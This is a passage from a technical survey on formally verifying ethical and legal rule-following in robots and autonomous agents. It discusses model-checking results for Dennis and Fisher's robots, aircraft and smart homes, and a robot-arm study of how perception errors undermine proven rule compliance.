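Guaranteed transitions also help here. To show that route 1 is really the best, it is enough to prove that no possible run on it has more than *k* violations and that every alternative has a guaranteed run with at least *k*. In the first row of the table, the run with two violations on route 2 is not guaranteed, so the check returns "unknown" instead of a false pass.

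In the table below, "yes" means that a proof on an over-approximating model also holds for the real system, as long as the model keeps the facts that the norm mentions. The rows on agency and duty also assume that the abstraction does not change the agent's actions, and the rows on duty further assume that it does not change the values of real histories.

| Norm or claim | Carries over? | Basis |
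|---|---|---|
| Ban or immediate duty | Yes | Theorem of Clarke and colleagues, applied here |
| Maintenance duty | Yes | Same theorem, applied here |
| Duty with a deadline | Yes, if the model's steps match the clock | Same theorem, applied here |
| At most *k* violations | Yes | Same theorem, applied here |
| Duty without a deadline | Yes, but extra loops often block the proof | Same theorem, applied here |
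| Strong permission written as an exception | Yes, as part of the ban | Same theorem, applied here |
| Weak permission; "a lawful option exists" | No, unless the steps are guaranteed or the model is bisimilar | Counterexample derived here; repair from Godefroid and colleagues |
| The agent sees to it that *A* (cstit, plain temporal content) | Yes | Derived here |
| The agent deliberately sees to it that *A* (dstit) | No | Derived here |
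| Dominance ought | No; duties can appear or disappear | Derived here |
| Duty found by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's checker | Yes, but the checker may miss duties | Derived here |
| As few violations as possible | No | Derived here |

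## Verifying ethical behaviour in robots

"Choose the least harmful option" is a comparative norm, so a proof that a simplified model follows it may not hold for the real system. But Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have verified several robots and software agents that follow norms like this. They have each robot or agent store its options and the predicted harm of each option, so the model checker only has to compare entries in its memory.

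### A robot that predicts who will fall into a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, started from a small robot that Winfield's group had built. It had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards the hole. Before acting, it simulated each action it could take next. It normally avoided collisions, but if a "person" was about to fall in, it could drive at them to make them swerve away. In the original experiments, it saved a lone person every time. With two people, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

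For the verification, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the part of the program that compares actions, called the consequence engine:

1. Predict what each available action would do to the humans and to the robot.
2. Score each outcome by its severity, for example 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.
3. Keep the actions with the lowest total for the humans.
4. Among these, keep the actions with the lowest total for the robot.

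The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

Because the model checker needs a finite number of states, Dennis and colleagues replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. They therefore proved, for each human, that if the human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to them, the human never falls in.

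That property can hold even when a human often falls into the hole. A probabilistic model checker calculated that human 1 never falls in, but human 2 does with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move takes it to the far corner, and from there the hole often blocks its way to human 2. When the robot has no safe path, the property requires nothing of it. The property held even when both humans were in danger at once and the robot could save only one, because the hole blocked the path to human 2 in every such case. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of the set-up.

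Their check of the consequence engine on its own is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the grid. They gave the engine four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 altogether. They also made the engine store the predicted outcomes and the selected actions as beliefs, meaning statements that the program records and treats as true. The model checker then proved properties such as these:

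- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same of every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, then every other action puts the human or the robot in the hole, or makes the human collide with something.

The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position where every available action is harmful. Its fixed order of priority is also too crude to express, for example, that a robot may come a little too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

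### An aircraft that ranks its plans

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the same idea to whole plans. Their agent, Ethan, controls a simulated unmanned aircraft. Its ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air, and Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical. If no ordinary plan applies, or all the applicable ones have failed, Ethan requests new plans from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate.

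Each principle has a rank that depends on the phase of flight, and violating a higher-ranked principle is graver. Ethan selects the plan whose gravest violation has the lowest rank. If two plans tie, it selects the one with fewer violations, starting with the gravest. The choice doesn't depend on how badly a plan violates a principle.

In one scenario another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

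| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule to turn right | 2 |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | Flying below 500 feet, hitting something on the ground, hitting an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

Ethan turns left. The other aircraft matches the turn, so Ethan returns to base.

Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, which covered every order in which Ethan might try the plans. They checked one formula for each principle. For example, they checked that if the selected plan risks hitting something on the ground, every other untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft. The model had only 54 states, and each proof took less than half a minute. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe the verified agent as choosing the most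 ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The four formulas establish that Ethan violates a principle only when its other options are at least as bad, meaning that each contains some violation that is grave enough. This is slightly weaker than the claim, sometimes made in accounts of Ethan, that all the other options must be worse. If turning left has failed and Ethan chooses the emergency landing instead of returning to base, all four formulas are still true because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the emergency landing also risks two further violations. Excluding that choice requires another formula that compares the lesser violations, and Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that Ethan always picks the best plan.

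### Why the comparison becomes an invariant

Suppose that the state of an agent records a rank *r* for each of three options, with a higher rank for a worse option, and also records which option the agent has chosen. "The agent chooses option 1 only if no other option is better" is then

G(*chosen*₁ → (*r*₁ ≤ *r*₂ ∧ *r*₁ ≤ *r*₃)),

and the other two options have formulas of the same shape. Everything inside the brackets is a fact about a single state. The formula is therefore an invariant, which means a condition that has to hold in every state, and every invariant is a safety property. An over-approximating abstraction preserves it as long as the model keeps the ranks and the choice.

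The property "as few violations as possible" did not carry over from a model to the actual system because the model's extra runs could make an alternative look worse than it was. Storing the options avoids this problem because the formula compares their recorded ranks, not the outcomes they would have led to.

However, the proof no longer covers whether the records are correct. For example, the care robot can take route 1, which involves one violation, or route 2, which involves none. If its software wrongly predicts two violations on route 2, the robot takes route 1 and still satisfies the invariant. The same happens if its planner never lists route 2. In Ethan's case, Dennis and colleagues wrote the list of plans and the labels by hand for each scenario, so the verification could not have found a mistake in either.

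In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that a proof can establish that a robot acts for the right reasons, but cannot guarantee that it will do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They built a successor to the hole-avoiding robot using two NAO humanoids, one of which played the human, and used Asimov's three laws as a test code of ethics. If every task suggested by the robot's controller leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept them. In single demonstration trials, the robot blocked the "human" from reaching a dangerous object, even when the robot had orders to go elsewhere.

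To verify the part that chooses a task, Bremner and colleagues had the model checker explore every possible result of comparing the tasks with one another. Verifying each law took under a minute with two tasks, but with three they gave up after a week.

Bremner and colleagues also ran into a false alarm. The model checker could not prove that the robot always ends up with some task, because its cases included cycles in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1, so that no task is best. They argue informally that real distances cannot produce such cycles. Excluding them removed the alarm and cut the three-task proofs to about three days each, on a model with 1.7 million states. They concede that such assumptions may be wrong, and suggest using software to monitor them while the robot runs. The robot in the rescue trials compared five tasks, more than any of the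 proofs covered.

### What an ethical specification should contain

In a survey of robots that reason about ethics, Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, list difficulties that would remain even if philosophers agreed on the right theory. Two of them concern the list of options and the labels:

- A robot must be able to propose actions as well as veto them. Sometimes it must first find something out. A home robot might ask whether a smoker knows the risks, and leave them alone if they do.
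- Different labels need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but it is little help in judging whether an action restricts somebody's freedom or passes private information around a family.

The robot must also balance several values, often within a fraction of a second, in a way that people can follow and engineers can verify. Dennis and Fisher remark that people put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy.

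Dennis and Fisher propose a separate module for each kind of evidence and an "arbiter" that applies the ethical rules to the results. Engineers can then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. They say that this architecture solves none of the difficulties, although it shows which module each one belongs to.

The rules might be wrong even if the evidence is perfect. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore want an ethical specification to include both properties establishing that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as Ethan's four formulas do, and properties establishing that the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios. They considered an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing, where the possible sites are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field.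 They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough to instead ask the people affected to approve the rules. Their example is a smart home that would not evacuate people during a fire at night because it followed the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses resources, and people's safety has a value of 10, so evacuation has a total value of 9. But people need the lights on to see their way out, so the doctrine forbids evacuation because a bad consequence, using resources, is the means to a good one, people's safety.

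Each line of that model looks harmless, and most people would probably have approved it. Its developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights, so it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

A scenario check finds this fault, but the check needs careful wording too. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, proved for two smart homes, one utilitarian and one Kantian, that

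G(*believes fire* → F *evacuate*).

The formula has no deadline, so a home that waits an hour satisfies it. A home with a broken smoke detector also satisfies it, because the home never believes there is a fire. Dennis and colleagues warn against treating their work as a complete solution and point out that the same technique could encode unethical behaviour just as well.

Verifying a robot's ethical behaviour once may not be enough. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system which learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios as those values change. Drechsler and Plump also want ethical verification throughout the development of an AI system.

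### A robot arm under written rules

None of these studies measured how often the labels are wrong. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, did so for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of three by three cells. They wrote its rules in defeasible deontic logic, where a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. The rulebook includes most of the kinds of norm discussed so far:

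- Ban: the cube must stay on the grid and out of the centre cell.
- Permission: a green sign permits the centre cell and overrides the ban.
- Checkpoint: a yellow sign requires the cube to visit a yellow cell first. The sign then turns green, or red if the cube has already been in the centre.
- Conflict: a red sign requires the cube to be in the centre, which the ban forbids. A further rule responds to this clash by forbidding the cube to move.
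- Repair: a cube that is wrongly in the centre must leave it.

(The rule about clashes has to depend on permissions that come from obligations. If the mere absence of a contrary duty were enough, a green sign would also freeze the cube, because it permits the centre without requiring it.)

The software receives a camera image and the arm's position, but not the cube's position. A neural network called a world model predicts the result of each possible push. Small networks called probes then read the cube's position from that prediction. The planner plans up to three pushes ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

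Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that differ only in how they treat a predicted violation:

- The "realistic" agent ignores it.
- The "social" agent discards any push that it predicts will break the law.
- The "deviant" agent accepts a violation if it brings the cube at least 6.7 centimetres closer to the goal, which is half the width of a cell.

Each agent played 400 episodes, with 50 variations on each of eight tasks. In every task the cube started opposite its goal, with the centre cell in between. An episode counted as lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

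The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of its episodes, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. One reason is that an unlawful entry can turn the sign red, which stops the cube permanently.

The social agent responded to the sign. When the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when a green sign permitted the move.

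In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during each episode. After three steps they turned the sign white and added a rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell when the sign is white. In 152 of 400 episodes the cube was in the centre when the sign changed, and in 112 of those it had been there lawfully under a green sign. The repair duty brought the cube into a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes, and the cube eventually returned to the start in 329 of all 400.

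### When the facts are wrong

Waldner and colleagues gave the social agent the cube's true position to find out how much of the law-breaking came from perception. With the same rules and planner, the agent obeyed the law in 93% of episodes. They attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points to errors in prediction and perception.

Half of those errors were under 1.9 centimetres, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide. But one in ten was at least 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

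By design, the social agent never chooses a push that it predicts will break the law. One could correctly prove this as an invariant, even though the agent broke the law in more than a third of its episodes. The theorem that extends proofs about a model to the real system requires atomic statements to have the same truth value in both, but this condition failed for "the cube is in the centre". The cube can therefore be in a forbidden cell even when the reasoning is sound and the rules are exactly as intended. Checking the rules for conflicts, as the tools for SLEEC rules do, would not reveal this problem.

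The repair duty was affected most. It came into force 129 times for the social agent, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. For the deviant agent, 57 of 141 repair duties were mistaken. These mistakes don't show up in the compliance figures, because the agent only wasted effort making up for something it hadn't done. They could be more serious for a care robot, because the nurse might stop paying attention if it kept reporting wrongful entries that never happened.

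The social agent obeyed the ban much more often when it treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side. With this safety margin, it obeyed the law in 88.7% of episodes, closing about 85% of the gap to perfect perception, and also reached the goal more often. There is little room for a larger margin because the 9-centimetre cube and the margin together take up 13 of the 13.3 centimetres beside the centre cell. The margin also does not cover the rare errors of a cell or more, for which Waldner and colleagues suggest statistical methods that estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

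With the margin, as with the cautious labels for merged states, the cube counts as being in the centre if any part of it *might* be. That is the safe choice for a ban, but using the same label to trigger the repair duty would cause even more mistaken repairs, so the two rules need different labels.

Waldner and colleagues could tell perception errors from reasoning errors because the software logs every legal decision with the rule and facts behind it, and the simulator provides the true state for comparison. The legal reasoning takes 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning takes 12.5 seconds per push. A robot outside a simulator could keep the same log, but someone would have to determine separately where the cube had actually been.

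### Four readings of one ban

Even with perfect perception, somebody has to decide what "in the centre cell" means. It could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube. It could also apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues took the episodes they had already recorded and scored the ban under all four combinations:

| Agent | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, whole path | Midpoint, at rest | Any part, at rest |
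|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Social | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Deviant | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |

The social agent's record ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% across the table's columns, although its behaviour is the same in each. (The 64.7% reported earlier covers the full set of rules, whereas the table covers only the ban.) An agent that planned its pushes under a different reading would also behave differently, but the study did not test this.

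In LTL, the ban is G ¬*centre* under all four readings, apart from the exception for a green sign. The readings differ in what the atomic statement *centre* means and in what counts as one step. If a state describes the cube only at rest, a corner can cross the forbidden cell during a push without violating the formula. This accounts for the difference between 83.3% and 65.5% for the social agent.

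Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule with the interpretation its drafters intended. They discovered how many interpretations their own ban allowed only when they built the environment and tried to enforce it, which a legislator would not normally do. The care robot's bathroom ban is also ambiguous, because it does not specify whether one wheel over the threshold counts as entering.
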